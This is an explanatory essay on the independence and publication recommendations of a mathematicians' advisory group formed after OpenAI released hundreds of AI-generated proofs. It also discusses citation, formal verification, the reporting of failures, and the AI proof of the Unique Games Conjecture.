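All the accounts agree that OpenAI approached the mathematicians first. The group writes on its website that, "in agreement with OpenAI", the mathematicians decided to "instead create an independent group". Its announcement on Tao's blog is nearly identical but lacks the word "instead", so someone who read only the blog post could take the group for a version of the board OpenAI had proposed.

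According to The Harvard Crimson, the mathematicians declined OpenAI's board and organized on their own. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," Wood said, adding that the group wanted to be able to advise any company.

Some journalists gave OpenAI a larger role. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the group as one that OpenAI "recently helped assemble". By contrast, Darth Sahara's *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the mathematicians formed an independent group instead of a board inside the company.

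These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed a board, the mathematicians turned it down in favor of a group of their own, and OpenAI agreed to work with that group. In that case, Wood stresses the refusal, and the group stresses OpenAI's consent to the alternative. TechSpot's wording is true only in that OpenAI chose whom to approach first. No account describes OpenAI choosing the remaining members.

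It is less clear how much OpenAI's consent mattered. The nine mathematicians didn't need anyone's permission to start a group and publish advice, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn about the results and to have much hope that the company would listen. OpenAI could have attached conditions to that cooperation, but no member has reported any beyond confidentiality.

The accounts may differ partly because the group was formed in haste. If OpenAI was responding to the open letter of 11 September, as Hairer writes, the approach, the refusal, the invitations to other members and the arrangements with the Institute took place within ten days. Internetua, citing The Verge, reported that some mathematicians, including one member of the group, called its formation confusing.

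### Pay and the Institute's support

The group states that its members "do not accept payment for this work", and Hairer confirms that they receive no monetary compensation. In a second article, Darth Sahara reported that, under OpenAI's terms, the company does not pay the members and the membership can change without its approval.

The words "for this work" don't rule out other ties, such as a research grant from an AI company or a paid consulting job at one. There is no evidence that any of the nine members has such an arrangement with OpenAI. The group's home page lists the members' academic posts but not their dealings with AI companies. Each member could clarify this with a short statement, like the one in which Gowers disclosed his dealings with OpenAI.

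The Institute for Advanced Study provides what Hairer calls technical support, which by 22 September meant mainly help with IT, legal matters and communications. The legal help in particular matters for independence, because if OpenAI asks the members to sign a confidentiality agreement, they need advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for OpenAI. The communications help matters too, because OpenAI's communications staff would have had their own reasons to soften a critical statement.

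The group's home page shows the Institute's name directly below the group's own and links to an entry on one of the Institute's project pages. De Lellis and Witten also hold posts at the Institute. The group therefore depends modestly on the Institute, and its independence from OpenAI could be affected if the Institute depended on OpenAI for money.

The Institute's known links to AI companies are with Google rather than OpenAI. In October 2025, *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* (Kohli and Rives, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind program to work with research institutions on using AI in mathematics. According to dig.watch's *Top institutes team up with Google DeepMind to spearhead AI-assisted mathematics*, the five partners are the Institute for Advanced Study, Imperial College London, the Simons Institute at Berkeley, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques in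 France and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in India. Google's support includes funding and access to three AI systems: Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model; AlphaEvolve, which searches for new algorithms; and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs.

Four of the nine members hold posts at these partners: De Lellis, Witten, Hairer (at Imperial) and Srivastava (at the Simons Institute). The group claims to be independent of every AI company, so a link to Google is relevant even though Google competes with OpenAI. A member whose employer gets money from Google might hesitate to criticize Google or be quicker to criticize OpenAI.

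Google's link to the group is probably too indirect to have much effect. Google supports the institutions, and nothing suggests that any of its money goes to the group. The group's request that AI labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models also applies to Google DeepMind. By late November OpenAI was the only company the group had singled out for criticism, but OpenAI had also released far more mathematics in bulk than anyone else. The group's response if Google does something similar would be a better test of whether the link matters.

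The Institute has also received private money from the technology industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt gave $2 million for a three-year program in theoretical machine learning that Sanjeev Arora had led there since 2017, according to *establishing a theoretical understanding of machine learning*. The gift was personal, supported research on why learning algorithms work, and came years before the group existed, so it has very little bearing on the group's independence.

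### Confidentiality

Hairer reports that only the nine members take part in the group's conversations. They presumably also talk to OpenAI, but they can discuss what they heard without anyone from the company present. Hairer writes that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whose advice they seek, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements".

OpenAI's terms, as Darth Sahara summarized them, also let the members speak without being asked and publish their own conclusions. OpenAI could not have stopped the nine professors from doing either unless they had signed away the right, but the terms are useful because they make it awkward for OpenAI to complain later.

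The importance of the confidentiality exception depends on details that neither side has published. An agreement that covers only the content of unreleased proofs would effectively end when OpenAI releases them. If it also covers what OpenAI told the group about its plans, and OpenAI rejects their advice, members may never be able to say so or explain why. Hairer wrote one day after the announcement, and members may have signed other documents since.

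Even a narrow agreement can put a member in a difficult position. If OpenAI tells the group in confidence that its model has solved a problem, a member who knows a doctoral student who has worked on that problem for two years can't warn the student. Knowing that a conjecture is true, or roughly how the proof goes, also gives the member a large advantage in their own research over colleagues who are still deciding which way to attack it.

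In October the group objected when OpenAI gave five physicists and mathematicians exclusive access to the Yang–Mills proof. The same objection would apply to the group if its members had access to OpenAI's unreleased results for long. The members haven't said how much they have seen. They could address this by keeping a dated record of which results OpenAI showed to whom and publishing it after each release.

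### The case against independence

A skeptic can argue that the group depends on OpenAI because OpenAI prompted its creation, gave it its first task, controls what it knows about the unreleased results and gains credibility from its involvement. These claims are all at least roughly true, but OpenAI's control of information is much stronger evidence of dependence than the rest.

OpenAI prompted the group's creation, but this matters less because the company kept no control over it. OpenAI can't dissolve the group, replace its members or cut their pay. It can stop talking to them, in which case they could still criticize it but would know less about what it was doing. The group's origin still has an effect because OpenAI's first approach influenced who joined. If the company chose people who were open to talking to it, as seems likely, they may have chosen colleagues with the same attitude,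 spreading it through the whole group.

OpenAI's choice of the group's first task raises a similar issue, because whoever chooses a question can influence the answer. OpenAI asked how to release its results, which assumes that it should be producing them. The group answered the question but also challenged that assumption. In October it commented on the Yang–Mills proof without being asked. So OpenAI's request didn't confine the group to one subject, although everything the group had published by late November was at least partly a response to something OpenAI did. Darth Sahara reported that OpenAI also planned to consult the members on academic standards and on the use of AI tools in mathematical research and teaching. If the group spends most of its time on OpenAI's questions, it will have less time for questions it chooses itself.

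OpenAI's control of information is a more serious problem. In September the members, like everyone else outside OpenAI, had to take the company's word for its results. If OpenAI described the backlog as smaller or better checked than it was, the members might not notice, and their advice would be wrong. For example, they might recommend releasing everything at once because they mistakenly believed that nearly all the proofs had Lean versions. OpenAI could steer their advice by choosing what to tell them, even if they were honest, unpaid and free to publish.

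Anyone can read a proof once it is public, but OpenAI's failed attempts and unreleased results stay inside the company. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said in October that it had given its model about 4,000 problems. Neither the group nor anyone else outside the company could check that number.

Other outsiders who work with OpenAI face a similar difficulty. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study AI systems, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They work under written protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)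 found the pilot much more restrictive.

OpenAI keeps its control under the assessors' terms, but the terms make that control easier to see. If OpenAI refuses an assessor a document, both sides can refer to a written procedure for disputes. The group has published no equivalent, and would benefit from one even though its job is different. For instance, the group could state which facts about a planned release it asked OpenAI for and which the company supplied.

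### Credibility and criticism

OpenAI also gains credibility from the group. According to TechSpot, the company said in October that it had followed the group's publication recommendations, but it had refused the request to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. Reece reacted favorably to the September announcement, which suggests that some outsiders thought better of the company, though that is one blogger's opinion.

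OpenAI probably wanted credibility, among other things. In a comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards. OpenAI already employs mathematicians, who know that a paper should cite earlier work, but they can't provide the approval of someone outside the company.

But a company can benefit from an outside opinion without controlling it. A clean audit, for example, gives a business credibility because the auditor could have found something wrong. An adviser can lose independence by holding back criticism to keep the relationship going, so the main question is whether the group's members have done so.

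The September recommendations are good evidence that the group had not lost its independence from OpenAI by then. AGMAI asked for the testing to stop before it gave any advice about publication, and added that "we do not endorse this practice". It also urged labs not to treat mathematical results as marketing for their models, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to help OpenAI's publicity. Hairer called the company's effort to engage with mathematicians "belated and minimal".

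The rebuke won the group some trust. The day after the recommendations came out, Capucci (2026) wrote on Mathstodon that he quite liked them, including how the group first invited the labs "to *not do it*".

The rebuke is stronger evidence of independence if a group under OpenAI's influence would have been unlikely to write it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking that the group is equally likely to be independent or influenced. If an independent group would open with such a rebuke half the time, and an influenced one a tenth of the time, the odds of independence rise from even to five to one. But OpenAI could refuse the request with little harm to itself, and did, so it had no great reason to prevent the rebuke. If an influenced group would write the same rebuke three times in ten, the odds rise only to five to three. Criticism that harms OpenAI is therefore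 better evidence of independence than criticism it can ignore.

The October statement on the Yang–Mills proof is better evidence of independence, because it opposed a particular decision while OpenAI was carrying it out. But the dispute also showed that OpenAI can recruit other advisers, and it can do so again for the next release if it finds the group too troublesome. The members aren't paid for their role, so they may not care about losing it. But if they think their advice does some good, they have a reason to keep OpenAI willing to listen, and that could soften their criticism over time without anyone at the company asking.

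### Other advisory bodies

In October 2025 OpenAI announced a more conventional advisory body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members advise it on how its products affect people's mental health. OpenAI selected the members and remains responsible for its own decisions. The board it first proposed to the mathematicians might have looked much like this council. The group has as little power over OpenAI as the council does, but OpenAI does not control the group's membership.

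Meta's Oversight Board has much more power than the group. Meta, then called Facebook, created it to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The company chose the first four co-chairs, helped them choose the other early members and put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board's work. On those measures the board started out less independent than the group. But its charter obliges Meta to carry out its rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. In May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave it indefinite. Facebook reviewed the penalty, as the ruling required, and set it at two years.

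Because the money is in a trust, Meta can't withdraw what it has already paid if it dislikes a ruling. The group avoids the problem by taking no money at all, which is simpler but limits how much work nine people with full-time jobs can do. A larger role, such as checking how OpenAI describes its results, would need paid staff. If AI companies paid those staff directly, the group would lose one of its clearest claims to independence.

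Mathematicians could also have relied on a professional society. The American Mathematical Society already had an advisory group on AI and the mathematical community. AMS's *Advisory Group On Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community Past Members* lists 11 people for 2023, with Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medalist at the Institute for Advanced Study, as chair. They include Heather Macbeth and Emily Riehl, who both work on formalizing mathematics, which none of the nine specializes in. A panel from the society would have drawn its authority from an organization whose members elect its leaders, and OpenAI would have had no part in choosing even the panel's first few members.

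The Oversight Board also makes recommendations on Meta's general policies, which aren't binding, but Meta has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. OpenAI could agree to do the same for the group's recommendations and still make every decision itself. At present it can respond only to the recommendations it likes.

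## What a lab should publish with a proof

In its September recommendations, the group sorted AI-written papers by whether a mathematician understands them. If somebody fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants that person to treat it like any other paper by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands it yet, the lab should follow a separate set of rules when it first releases the proof, and then support efforts to understand it.

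The group based this division on the usual expectation that authors can answer for their own work, which a lab can't do with a proof nobody understands. The group still wanted labs to release significant results as soon as possible, rather than keep such a proof private until somebody understands it. The group's rules for these papers mostly cover things a reader would otherwise learn from the author, such as where an idea came from and which other approaches failed.

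The rules require neither a named author nor a journal submission. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton criticized OpenAI for providing neither with its October release. He thought that unsigned papers imply that mathematics is no longer a human endeavor, and that mathematicians can't digest results that bypass the journals. The group's position on authorship is easy to defend, because an employee who signed a proof without understanding it would be promising to answer questions that they couldn't answer. Its position on journals is harder to defend. A referee needs someone to question, but an editor could at least find an expert willing to read the proof.

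### Citing earlier ideas

A lab should search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model produced the ideas independently. Mathematicians already cite an earlier paper when they find that it contains a lemma they proved without using it.

As profbachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration*, a mathematician may spend years on one theorem and get only a line on a CV for it. Later jobs, grants and invitations depend on other authors giving credit. A missing citation has little effect on an AI lab, but it could hurt a postdoc applying for jobs that year.

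Proofs and Prompts includes Roman Sauer's reaction to OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". His favorite trick, replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, a quite different subject, appeared in the solutions, along with two papers that use or extend it. A specialist in either problem might not know those papers, so a search limited to the problem's own field could easily miss them.

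A language model can do much of this search, which is partly why the group considers it the lab's job. But a model can also return 200 loosely related papers, and citing them all would hide the few that matter. The group asked for the papers that first introduced the ideas. That list is much shorter and takes more judgment to compile.

### A readable write-up

The lab should also have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The group complained that "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" make some AI-written proofs almost impossible to follow. Wilton's first impression was that the October papers varied wildly in quality.

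A Lean proof with a poor write-up can show that a statement is true, but people also need to understand the proof. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, an engineer might ask whether an algorithm always finishes when they need a bound on how long it takes. A one-word answer wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a readable proof might, by showing what the argument does and doesn't establish.

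Even if current models write badly, the group says, a lab still has to do the best it can with them, and mathematicians may need support to do the rest. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. The resulting report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), calls turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics an important contribution, and recommends that departments credit such work when they hire and promote.

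A model that rewrites a proof to improve the prose can hide a gap or introduce an error. The group encouraged labs to release the model's original output too. A reader who gets stuck in the rewritten version can then check whether the original contains the missing step.

### Where to put the proof

Hairer had complained about results that appeared on the companies' own websites. The group asked labs to deposit results promptly in scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls. A repository should give each paper a permanent, citable identifier and record every later change. Ideally, it would also let readers comment on papers.

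An incident a week later showed why changes should be recorded. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Anyone building on these manuscripts needed to know about the withdrawals and which version they had read. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in its GitHub repository, but the owner of a repository can delete it or rewrite its history, so the record is permanent only if the owner keeps it intact.

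The preprint server arXiv meets most of the group's conditions. It assigns permanent identifiers and keeps old versions, but readers can't comment on papers there. It also doesn't accept an AI program as an author, which is a problem when no person can answer for a proof. In *ProofForum* (2026), Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, proposed a site for such proofs a week before the recommendations came out. He wants mathematicians to be able to discuss AI-written results there, correct them, work out who deserves credit and eventually validate them. The Harvard summit also supported repositories for AI-generated results. Such a site will need experts to comment on hundreds of papers, and allowing comments doesn't ensure that they will.

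### The model, its prompts and the cost

For each result, the group wants the lab to publish the name of the model, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's chain of thought, the time it took and the estimated cost of the computation. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem.

The model's name lets people compare results from the same system, and try to repeat them if the lab later releases the model. While the model remains internal, the name is much less useful to outsiders. A month before the recommendations, Guo (2026) argued in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that authors should normally describe what their AI tools did instead of advertising a product. Guo was writing about how to judge human authors who use AI, so this isn't a direct reply to the group. The concern still applies, because a lab that prints its model's name on hundreds of theorems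 gets publicity from each one. But the name is also a basic fact about the experiment, so a lab could state it once in the technical record and explain there which steps the model carried out.

Prompts matter because a person can put the main idea of a proof into one. "Prove this conjecture" gives the model only the problem, while "Prove this conjecture by adapting the method of the attached paper" may give it the hardest step. Trombetti asked who contributed what when someone reaches a proof after hundreds of prompts, having chosen the problem, guided the search and selected the final argument. In a dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes, the prompts could show whether someone at the lab suggested a rival's approach, but not what the model had learned in training.

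A mathematician can learn from a summary of the reasoning which approaches the model abandoned, and a proof is often easier to understand when you know why a simpler idea fails. Labs usually keep the full chain of thought private, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. The group asked only for a summary, which made the rule easier for labs to accept, but a reader can't tell what a summary leaves out. Leech and colleagues objected when OpenAI called its compressed summaries "reasoning traces".

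Time and cost help people judge who else could do the same. For the October release, OpenAI gave an average equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues converted, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000 a result. That range is so wide that a lab's own estimate would be an improvement. An average also doesn't show which results cost the most. OpenAI said that its theorem on the Riemann zeta function, one of the most striking results, didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues took this to mean that it used far more computing. The advisory group had asked for figures for each result.

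Even those figures could mislead, because they leave out failed attempts at other problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi discussed a price of $2,000 for OpenAI's August work and noted that one should also count failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. If every attempt costs $2,000 and one in 50 succeeds, a solution costs $100,000 on average, although the lab could truthfully report $2,000 for each solution it published.

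### Formal proofs and their status

The group recommends that labs formalize proofs as far as possible. It also specifies which files should come with the Lean code, the most important being a "challenge file for comparator". Comparator is a program that checks that a Lean proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate challenge file, without relying on extra assumptions. A skeptical reader can then ignore thousands of lines of proof and study only the challenge file and the definitions it uses.

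How much this helps depends on the statement. OpenAI's zeta-function theorem takes nine lines to state in Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging the statement. A theorem about objects not yet defined in Lean might need hundreds of lines of new definitions that someone would have to check.

The group also suggested adding data that link each part of the paper to the matching part of the code. Without these links, the paper and the Lean proof could contain different arguments for the same theorem, and the Lean check would then give no assurance about the paper's argument.

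If formalizing a proof would cause an unacceptable delay, the lab can publish without a complete formalization but should state how much has been formalized. The group's example is a proof formalized "modulo standard results", in which the code assumes some accepted theorems that nobody has yet formalized. This is often reasonable, but readers need the list of assumptions, because if the code states one of them slightly too strongly, the kernel will accept a proof that depends on something false.

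This exception may become less important. OpenAI needed only 17 hours to formalize its Navier–Stokes proof. In November, *Transformation* (2026), Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in a headline that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs is changing math. As formalization gets easier, labs will have fewer excuses for leaving it out. The Harvard summit nevertheless wanted formal proof to supplement existing practice, and Harvard CMSA rejected the idea that formal or AI-based checks could replace the authors' responsibility for a paper.

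### Counting the failures

With each solution, a lab should document how it came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also publish a document that lists them all, explains how it chose the problems and gives the number of comparable problems its models tried and failed to solve.

An invented example shows why the failures matter. Suppose Labs A and B each announce that a model has solved 12 open problems, but Lab A tried 15 problems and Lab B tried 200. Suppose also that each lab accepts a wrong proof for 2% of the problems its model can't solve.

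| | Lab A | Lab B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems tried | 15 | 200 |
| Solutions announced | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate | 80% | 6% |
| Wrong proofs to expect among the 12 | Almost none | About 4 |

A doctoral student working on a similar problem should react very differently to the two announcements, even though they look identical. Lab A's model will probably solve the student's problem if the lab tries it next, and Lab B's probably won't. The student should also trust Lab B's proofs less. Its model fails on roughly 190 problems, and if 2% of those failures produce wrong proofs that go undetected, that is about 4 wrong proofs. Lab A's model has only about three failures in total. A full Lean check would catch most wrong proofs, so the difference in trust matters mainly for results that a lab hasn't formalized.

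OpenAI may have had a record like Lab B's in August, when it published ten results. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them. He didn't know how good the source was, but thought the number was within the expected range. theHigherGeometer worked out a success rate of about 2% and found it "a lot less shiny" than an announcement about a single famous problem. A commenter on Calegari's blog mentioned another rumor, that OpenAI had plenty of results it hadn't released. If that rumor is true, 2% is too low, and only OpenAI could say by how much. The group's rule doesn't address this, because it covers failures but not solutions that a lab holds back.

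The phrase "comparable difficulty" is also open to argument, and a lab that decides after the fact which failures were comparable can produce almost any success rate. Leech and colleagues contrasted the October release, in which OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, with a rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the later list may have contained harder problems.

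Fixing the list in advance avoids this. First Proof, a benchmark of research-level problems, gave the same ten problems to four AI systems, and Nature reported that the best system solved six. Readers could also see that it had missed four, and that three problems were not solved by any system. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, though. If they were a random sample of similar problems, six successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

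A lab should also report how many times its model attempted each problem, which the group didn't ask for. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The lab could report that its model solves about 87% of such problems, although a user who tried once would fail 98% of the time.

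How a lab chose its problems matters for other reasons. According to Scientific American, one concern behind the Leiden Declaration was that companies may pick questions that show off their models but have little effect on mathematics. A lab may also pick a problem because of rumors about other people's progress, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. Under the group's rule, it should disclose that every time.

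These rules don't limit how many papers a lab may release in a day. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to publishing this way altogether and called OpenAI's October release "a demonstration of power". A better account of the failures wouldn't have answered that objection.

### Results as marketing

The group also "strongly" recommended that labs not use mathematical results to market their models. It wrote that this practice has large negative externalities, or harms to people outside a transaction. A lab that announces a famous theorem may gain customers, but referees get more work and a student may lose a thesis topic. Capucci said he liked the point about externalities, among others.

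This is the hardest rule to check, because a truthful announcement of a great theorem promotes the model that proved it, whatever the lab intends. The group gave no test for telling announcement from promotion, but timing would be a reasonable one. A lab could avoid announcing theorems in the same week as a product launch or funding round, and could hold the press release until outside experts have had time to read the published paper.

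### Hard cases

Suppose a proof runs to 80 pages, and one mathematician at the lab understands the first 40 but has only a Lean check for the rest. The ordinary route requires someone who "fully understands" the paper, so this person doesn't qualify. The special rules apply if the lab goes by their text, which refers to output that the people who prompted the AI don't understand. Their heading doesn't quite fit, because it covers papers not yet understood "by anybody". The lab could follow the special rules and name the mathematician who can explain the first half.

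The case is harder when two people each understand a different 40 pages. The Harvard summit would let them sign the paper together if they "collectively understand" it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. The group's wording seems to require one person who understands everything, although many good papers by human authors wouldn't meet that requirement.

A lab also has an incentive to exaggerate how much its employees understand. If an employee declares that they fully understand a proof, the lab can publish it by the ordinary route and avoid most of the disclosure, because traditional norms don't require prompts, computing costs or a count of failures. Public talks provide some protection, because a speaker who can't explain part of the proof will probably be asked about it. A simpler solution would be to apply the rules on prompts, costs and failures to every result that a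 lab's model largely produced, whoever understands it.

The group asked for the prompts without making an exception for trade secrets, which prompts may contain, for example in instructions for coordinating thousands of agents. A lab could reasonably withhold instructions that it gives the model for every problem, as long as it marks the gap and describes what is missing. It should publish anything specific to the problem, because readers need to know about hints on the mathematics to assign credit. An outside mathematician could read the full prompt in confidence and confirm that the withheld part contains no such hints.

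The hardest case is an idea that the model absorbed in training and nobody can trace. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a notice about the Leiden Declaration, raises the question of how to tell a truly new AI proof from a clever reworking of existing work. The citation rule avoids much of this problem. The lab has to cite the first paper that contains the idea whether the model copied it, partly memorized it or found it independently, so nobody needs to establish which happened.

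The rule doesn't help if the idea never appeared in a paper. A literature search will find nothing if the idea came from a seminar, a deleted forum post or a conversation with a chatbot. The lab is in the best position to look further because only it can search its training data, but the group didn't ask for such a search. Without one, mathematicians have to rely on someone recognizing their own idea, as Sauer did, and on a repository that records the correction.

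## Human understanding, its funding, and access to models

The group wants labs to publish prompts, citations and readable write-ups so that mathematicians can learn to understand proofs that nobody understands yet. On its home page, AGMAI writes that recent events raise urgent questions about the long-term prospects for "deep human understanding of mathematics". Its advice on funding and access to models follows from that concern.

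### What counts as understanding

AGMAI's September recommendations do not formally define understanding, but they list what authors normally do: understand their argument, check it themselves, take full responsibility for it, and give talks where colleagues can question them. The group also hopes that mathematicians will assimilate AI-written results and find applications for them. So mathematicians understand a proof, in the group's sense, when several of them can explain why it works, answer questions about it, and use its ideas elsewhere. The topologist William Thurston expressed this view of mathematics in 1994, when he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

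Knowing that a statement is true is different from understanding why, even in an easy case. The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove this, you can check that it holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Lean accepts that proof at once. You can also picture a square of n × n dots and add an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots along two sides to make the next square. The algebra proves just as much about squares, but the picture is more likely to lead someone to try the same thing with cubes, where the successive layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots and the totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64.

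A readable text helps people understand a proof only if the text contains one. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several of OpenAI's October papers in his area, but that they were too vague for him to regard as proofs.

More than one expert also needs to understand a proof. If only one can follow it, nobody can tell whether that expert has missed something. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about sums of whole numbers, and very few other mathematicians could follow it. Six years later Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap, which Mochizuki denied. The group expects authors to give talks, which help spread understanding beyond one person.

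### The Unique Games proof

In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, made a conjecture about a kind of coloring puzzle. The puzzle is a network of points joined by lines, and you have to give each point one of a fixed set of colors. Each line has a rule that pairs up the colors at its two ends, so the color of one end determines the color of the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by coloring one point, letting the rules determine the colors of the points connected to it, and starting again with a different color if you reach a contradiction.

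This method fails if even the best coloring breaks a few rules. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns two types of puzzle, one in which some coloring obeys at least 99% of the rules and one in which no coloring obeys more than 1%. Khot conjectured that, with enough colors, telling the two types apart is NP-hard, however close the percentages are to 100 and 0. If he is right, an efficient method for telling them apart could also be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which hardly any computer scientist thinks is possible.

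The conjecture matters because, as the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* explains, it implies that even a good approximate solution is out of reach for many practical problems. One such problem is Max-Cut, which involves splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

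OpenAI's October release included a proof that *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new techniques in the release, describes as a procedure for turning any 3SAT formula into a coloring puzzle. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, with three variables in each condition. If some choice of values meets all the conditions, the puzzle has a coloring that obeys at least 99% of the rules. Otherwise, no coloring obeys more than 1%. Since 3SAT is NP-hard, telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is also NP-hard. According to the survey, the formalization covers the full statement in 475 Lean files. They include new formal proofs of several large theorems from earlier work, so readers don't have to take those on trust. There is now little reason to doubt the conjecture.

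Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, has worked toward proving the conjecture for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes text messages she sent Aaronson, her husband, on the night of the release. She thought the paper presenting the proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. In her view, the citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. When she asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what the central construction guarantees, it pieced together an answer from claims all over the paper.

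Proofs in this area usually encode each color as a long string of bits, so that a few random checks can expose a bad coloring. Moshkovitz reported that OpenAI's model had produced a completely new code, with a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness", but she suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. Aaronson wrote the next day that no human appeared to have understood "just about *any*" of the new proofs yet.

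These were first impressions, and any long proof is confusing at first. They are better evidence of how well the proof was written than of how hard the argument will turn out to be. Later in October, *What the Machine Invented* explained the main new idea. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed using more complicated checks, of higher degree, but couldn't combine them with the rest of the argument. OpenAI's model kept the checks simple and changed the random noise in them, which let it use an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra without modification. Specialists can learn from this explanation what earlier attempts were missing, which they couldn't have learned from the Lean check's success.

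That is a real step toward understanding, but briefly describing an idea shows much less understanding than defending every step in a seminar. On 23 October the Chinese news site Huxiu reported that the field had not yet fully confirmed OpenAI's results. Specialists may have got much further by December. A shorter proof, or lecture notes by someone outside OpenAI, would be good evidence that they had.

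People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Hundreds of papers assume the Unique Games Conjecture, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. But even using a theorem can require some knowledge of its proof. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (October 2026), which still treats the statement as a conjecture, needs a version in which the network has two sides and all the points on a side have the same number of lines. OpenAI's theorem may not provide that directly. The conversion is probably routine, but somebody has to know enough about the construction to do it.

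Mathematicians have got much further in understanding an AI proof of the Komlós conjecture. The conjecture is that, given any number of arrows of length at most 1, you can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant, whatever the dimension. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes how an AI research agent called Odin produced a technical proof using a lot of heavy machinery. Afonso Bandeira then wrote up a simplified version, which is possible if you don't need the best constant. Karingula and Lovett found a proof that needed still less machinery, and Nikhil Bansal explained how another, algorithmic proof differs from earlier attempts.

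### The three principles

AGMAI based its recommendations on three principles. Labs should responsibly release significant results as soon as possible. A lab that releases work nobody understands must ensure that human understanding follows, and should provide significant support for this, including money. The work of understanding the results must remain "organic and community led".

The argument for releasing proofs quickly is that nobody outside a lab can start to understand a proof the lab is holding back, and rumors can do harm in the meantime. On 11 September Minzer, a professor at MIT, began getting messages that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and might announce it any day, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had a proof of a weaker relative, the 4-to-1 conjecture, but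 were still writing it up. Their theorem implies that even when the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that neighbors differ, finding such a coloring with any fixed larger number of colors is NP-hard.

Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the three rushed out a 95-page preprint on 14 September. They could explain their theorem, and they noted on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the text was not in the state they wanted. OpenAI published its stronger result 22 days later. If it had released the result earlier, the three would not have had to guess, though they would still have been disappointed.

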